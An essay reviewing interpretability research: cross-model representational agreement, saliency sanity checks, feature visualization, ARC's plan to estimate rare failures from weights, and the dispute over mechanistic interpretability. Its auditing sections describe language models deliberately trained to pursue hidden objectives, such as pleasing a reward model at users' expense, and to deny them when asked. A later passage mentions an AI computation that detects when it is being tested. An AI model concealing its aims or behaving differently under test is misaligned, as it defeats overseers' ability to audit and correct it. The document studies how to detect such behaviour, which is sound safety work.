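In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with up to 15 million images. The vision model could now find a car in the same pose, and the language model could find a caption about the same make, but the two matches were usually different cars.

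The agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the fall isn't just an effect of the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

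On a standard set of photographs, agreement rose as captions got longer and more detailed, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models kept getting closer to vision models. They extended the 2024 trend line to newer models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted agreement between the language and vision models less accurately than guessing the average would have. On two older tests, of common sense and next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

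*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced some of this to the captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. With detailed captions written by people, 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their agreement with a vision model (0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so their informativeness seems to matter more than their length. Results on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

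These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours. Ten neighbours is about 1% of the collection, so the test measures agreement on broad categories. On the detailed captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The best-supported version of the hypothesis is therefore also less informative. Statements about how networks represent coarse categories apply to both vision and language models, but statements about fine structure generalize much better between models trained on the same kind of data.

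*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that no similarity score of this type can establish what a network represents. Suppose an internal state activates for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and always be correct. Both readings predict the same correlations. Agreement between two networks doesn't settle which reading is right, because they may share the ambiguity.

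### When inside access made explanations worse

The tests so far concern how widely a method or finding applies. The slogan also implies that researchers who look inside a system should lose generality but get stronger results. Two experiments cited in the 2022 thread cast doubt on this.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a classifier's answer depends on. Rumbelow makes them by covering patches of the image, but other methods use gradients, which require access to the network's internals. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. This destroys everything a network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Some of the gradient-based maps passed this test, but others barely changed and resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

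When a commenter raised the problem, Rumbelow replied that it affects only some gradient-based methods, and that it doesn't affect maps made by covering patches of the image in the same way. This is plausible, because such a map consists of the network's own outputs, which change when its weights do. But the map can mislead in another way, since a photograph with a grey square on it may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

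The other experiment tested feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The resulting images are often strange patterns. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people such images and asked which of two new photographs would activate the same unit more. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants, who instead saw ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly, were right 92% of the time.

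Both techniques look inside the network, since the researchers had to read the unit's activations to find the photographs. The result therefore doesn't favor black-box study, though the commenter who cited it took it as a success for a simple model-agnostic technique. The simpler technique needs no gradients and did better, which is a reason to test elaborate methods against simple ones. The commenter also noted that the comparison was not quite fair, because the synthetic images were meant for detailed study of mechanisms, not quick predictions.

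### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Auditing trials give a more direct comparison, because the organizers know what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and co-authors (2025) trained a language model with a secret aim, which was to do whatever it predicted the automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even when this made its answers worse for the user. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model.

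Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered its aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not discover the aim.

One would expect this outcome if inside access gives stronger results, but the trial is too small to establish that. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. Training data can reveal what a model was taught without anyone examining its activations, so it's impossible to tell from this trial how much the weights contributed.

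*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors, allows many more comparisons. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful, so the result may partly reflect how well current agents use each tool.

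A planted behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation is relatively easy to find with prompts. Misbehaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger would be much harder to find, for the same reasons that limit black-box tests of stability. The benchmark is good evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit with current tools, but weaker evidence about behaviour designed to stay hidden under questioning.

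### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. An auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. The auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate such rates from a network's weights, without first observing a failure. One of its researchers describes the programme in a post that he presents as his own view.

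The central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture and any desired precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Random sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

ARC has no full definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post's example is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Someone might check 1,000 of these numbers and find that 520 do.

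- A sampling estimator assumes that the other numbers are similar and answers 52%.
- A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others. The 1,000 checked numbers then change only their own contribution to the total, and the answer is about 50.000002%.

The mechanistic answer depends on the assumption that the numbers are unrelated, which mathematicians haven't proved. If that assumption were false, the estimator could be badly wrong. ARC's researchers expect that the failure would then have an explanation, which they could give to the estimator as advice.

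A single artificial neuron shows how such a method can save work. Suppose the neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. A short calculation gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by running the neuron on random inputs would take about 340,000 inputs for a typical error of 0.001.

In a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each layer feeds only the next, the outputs of one layer no longer follow an exact bell curve. ARC's algorithm describes them with a set of summary numbers, starting with averages and variances, and calculates each layer's summary from the previous layer's. Adding more summary numbers makes the estimate of the network's average output more accurate for most settings of the weights. According to the post, this method is more efficient than sampling for random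 multilayer perceptrons with bell-curve inputs.

This structural method outperforms a black-box method at its own task and covers a wide class of networks, but not yet trained networks, which matter most. Training gives a network's weights structure that random weights lack, and this may cause an estimator for random networks to fail. The group plans to detect this structure during training and supply it to the estimator as advice, but acknowledges in the post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

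The principle is general, but ARC has to work out a new estimator for each type of network. According to the post, the group still learns something important from each one. Interior-point methods are similar, since they have a general theory but users must find a barrier for each new shape. The general principle still gives researchers a starting point for each new architecture.

One reason the finished weights might not be enough comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that, given two equally long programs that behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. If training produced weights scrambled like this, an analyst might learn little more from them than from querying the network. ARC therefore wants to follow training and record structure as it forms, which requires even more access than opening the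 finished network.

The plan treats the questions people ask an AI system as a black box. Nobody can calculate from first principles how often people ask for help with homework, for example, so the group would estimate this from samples. The post argues that this is safe because nothing has optimized the public's questions to deceive an investigator, whereas training may have optimized a model to look good.

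### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the features and circuits that produce it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that this is probably the wrong level for studying something so complex. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit in roughly a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

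They support this with two earlier findings. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but on another data set it responded most strongly to different sentences. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, but their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. The Chinchilla result shows that a finding about a circuit can also depend on the inputs used to find it. This weakens the suggestion by the commenter with the dolphin example that circuits would reveal what black-box tests miss.

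Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Since the probe also uses the network's internals, this result counts against one way of describing them, not against access to them.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, makes a related argument based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its future state than to let it run. The post suggests that advanced AI systems and their surroundings will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. Simplified models might still make reliable predictions about them, but only limited ones, such as whether an effect will rise or fall. This is close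 to the slogan's claim that general insights are weak, but the reason is the system's complexity rather than the specificity of its structure.

A commenter replying under the post accepted that nobody will predict an advanced system's every action without running it, but argued that knowing its internals in detail can support coarse predictions. People can't foresee the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, but someone who saw that it searches ahead and prefers positions that lead to a win could predict, without watching a game, that it will play well. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI system is being tested, alter its result, and see whether the system starts to misbehave. The commenter called this example unrealistically optimistic but didn't think irreducibility ruled it out.

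The post's author agreed that coarse information about a model's internals might be worth having, but was still somewhat pessimistic about getting it. ARC's result on random perceptrons supports the commenter on a small scale. Running the network may be the only way to learn its output for a particular input, but learning its average output takes less computation than running it on many inputs. It is still unknown whether the same is true of a trained model's rare failures.

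The reply also applies to part of the argument about terabytes and paragraphs. A paragraph can't reproduce everything a model does, but it may be enough to answer one question about the model. The worry about unusual cases is harder to dismiss, because an explanation that is accurate on ordinary inputs may omit the exception that matters. Black-box tests have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

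Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them. This isn't a return to black boxes, because researchers have to read and change activations to do it. It is structural analysis at a coarser level, like a population geneticist's use of fitness.

Even this division may be less sharp than it looks. A reader who replied to their article described an experiment on a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The experimenters used sparse autoencoders, the tool that the article criticizes, to find patterns of the kind it recommends. Removing 13 of the 15 features that this training had added at one layer barely changed the model's predictions. When the experimenters grouped features that tended to be active together, three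 of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. The result is self-reported and comes from one model.
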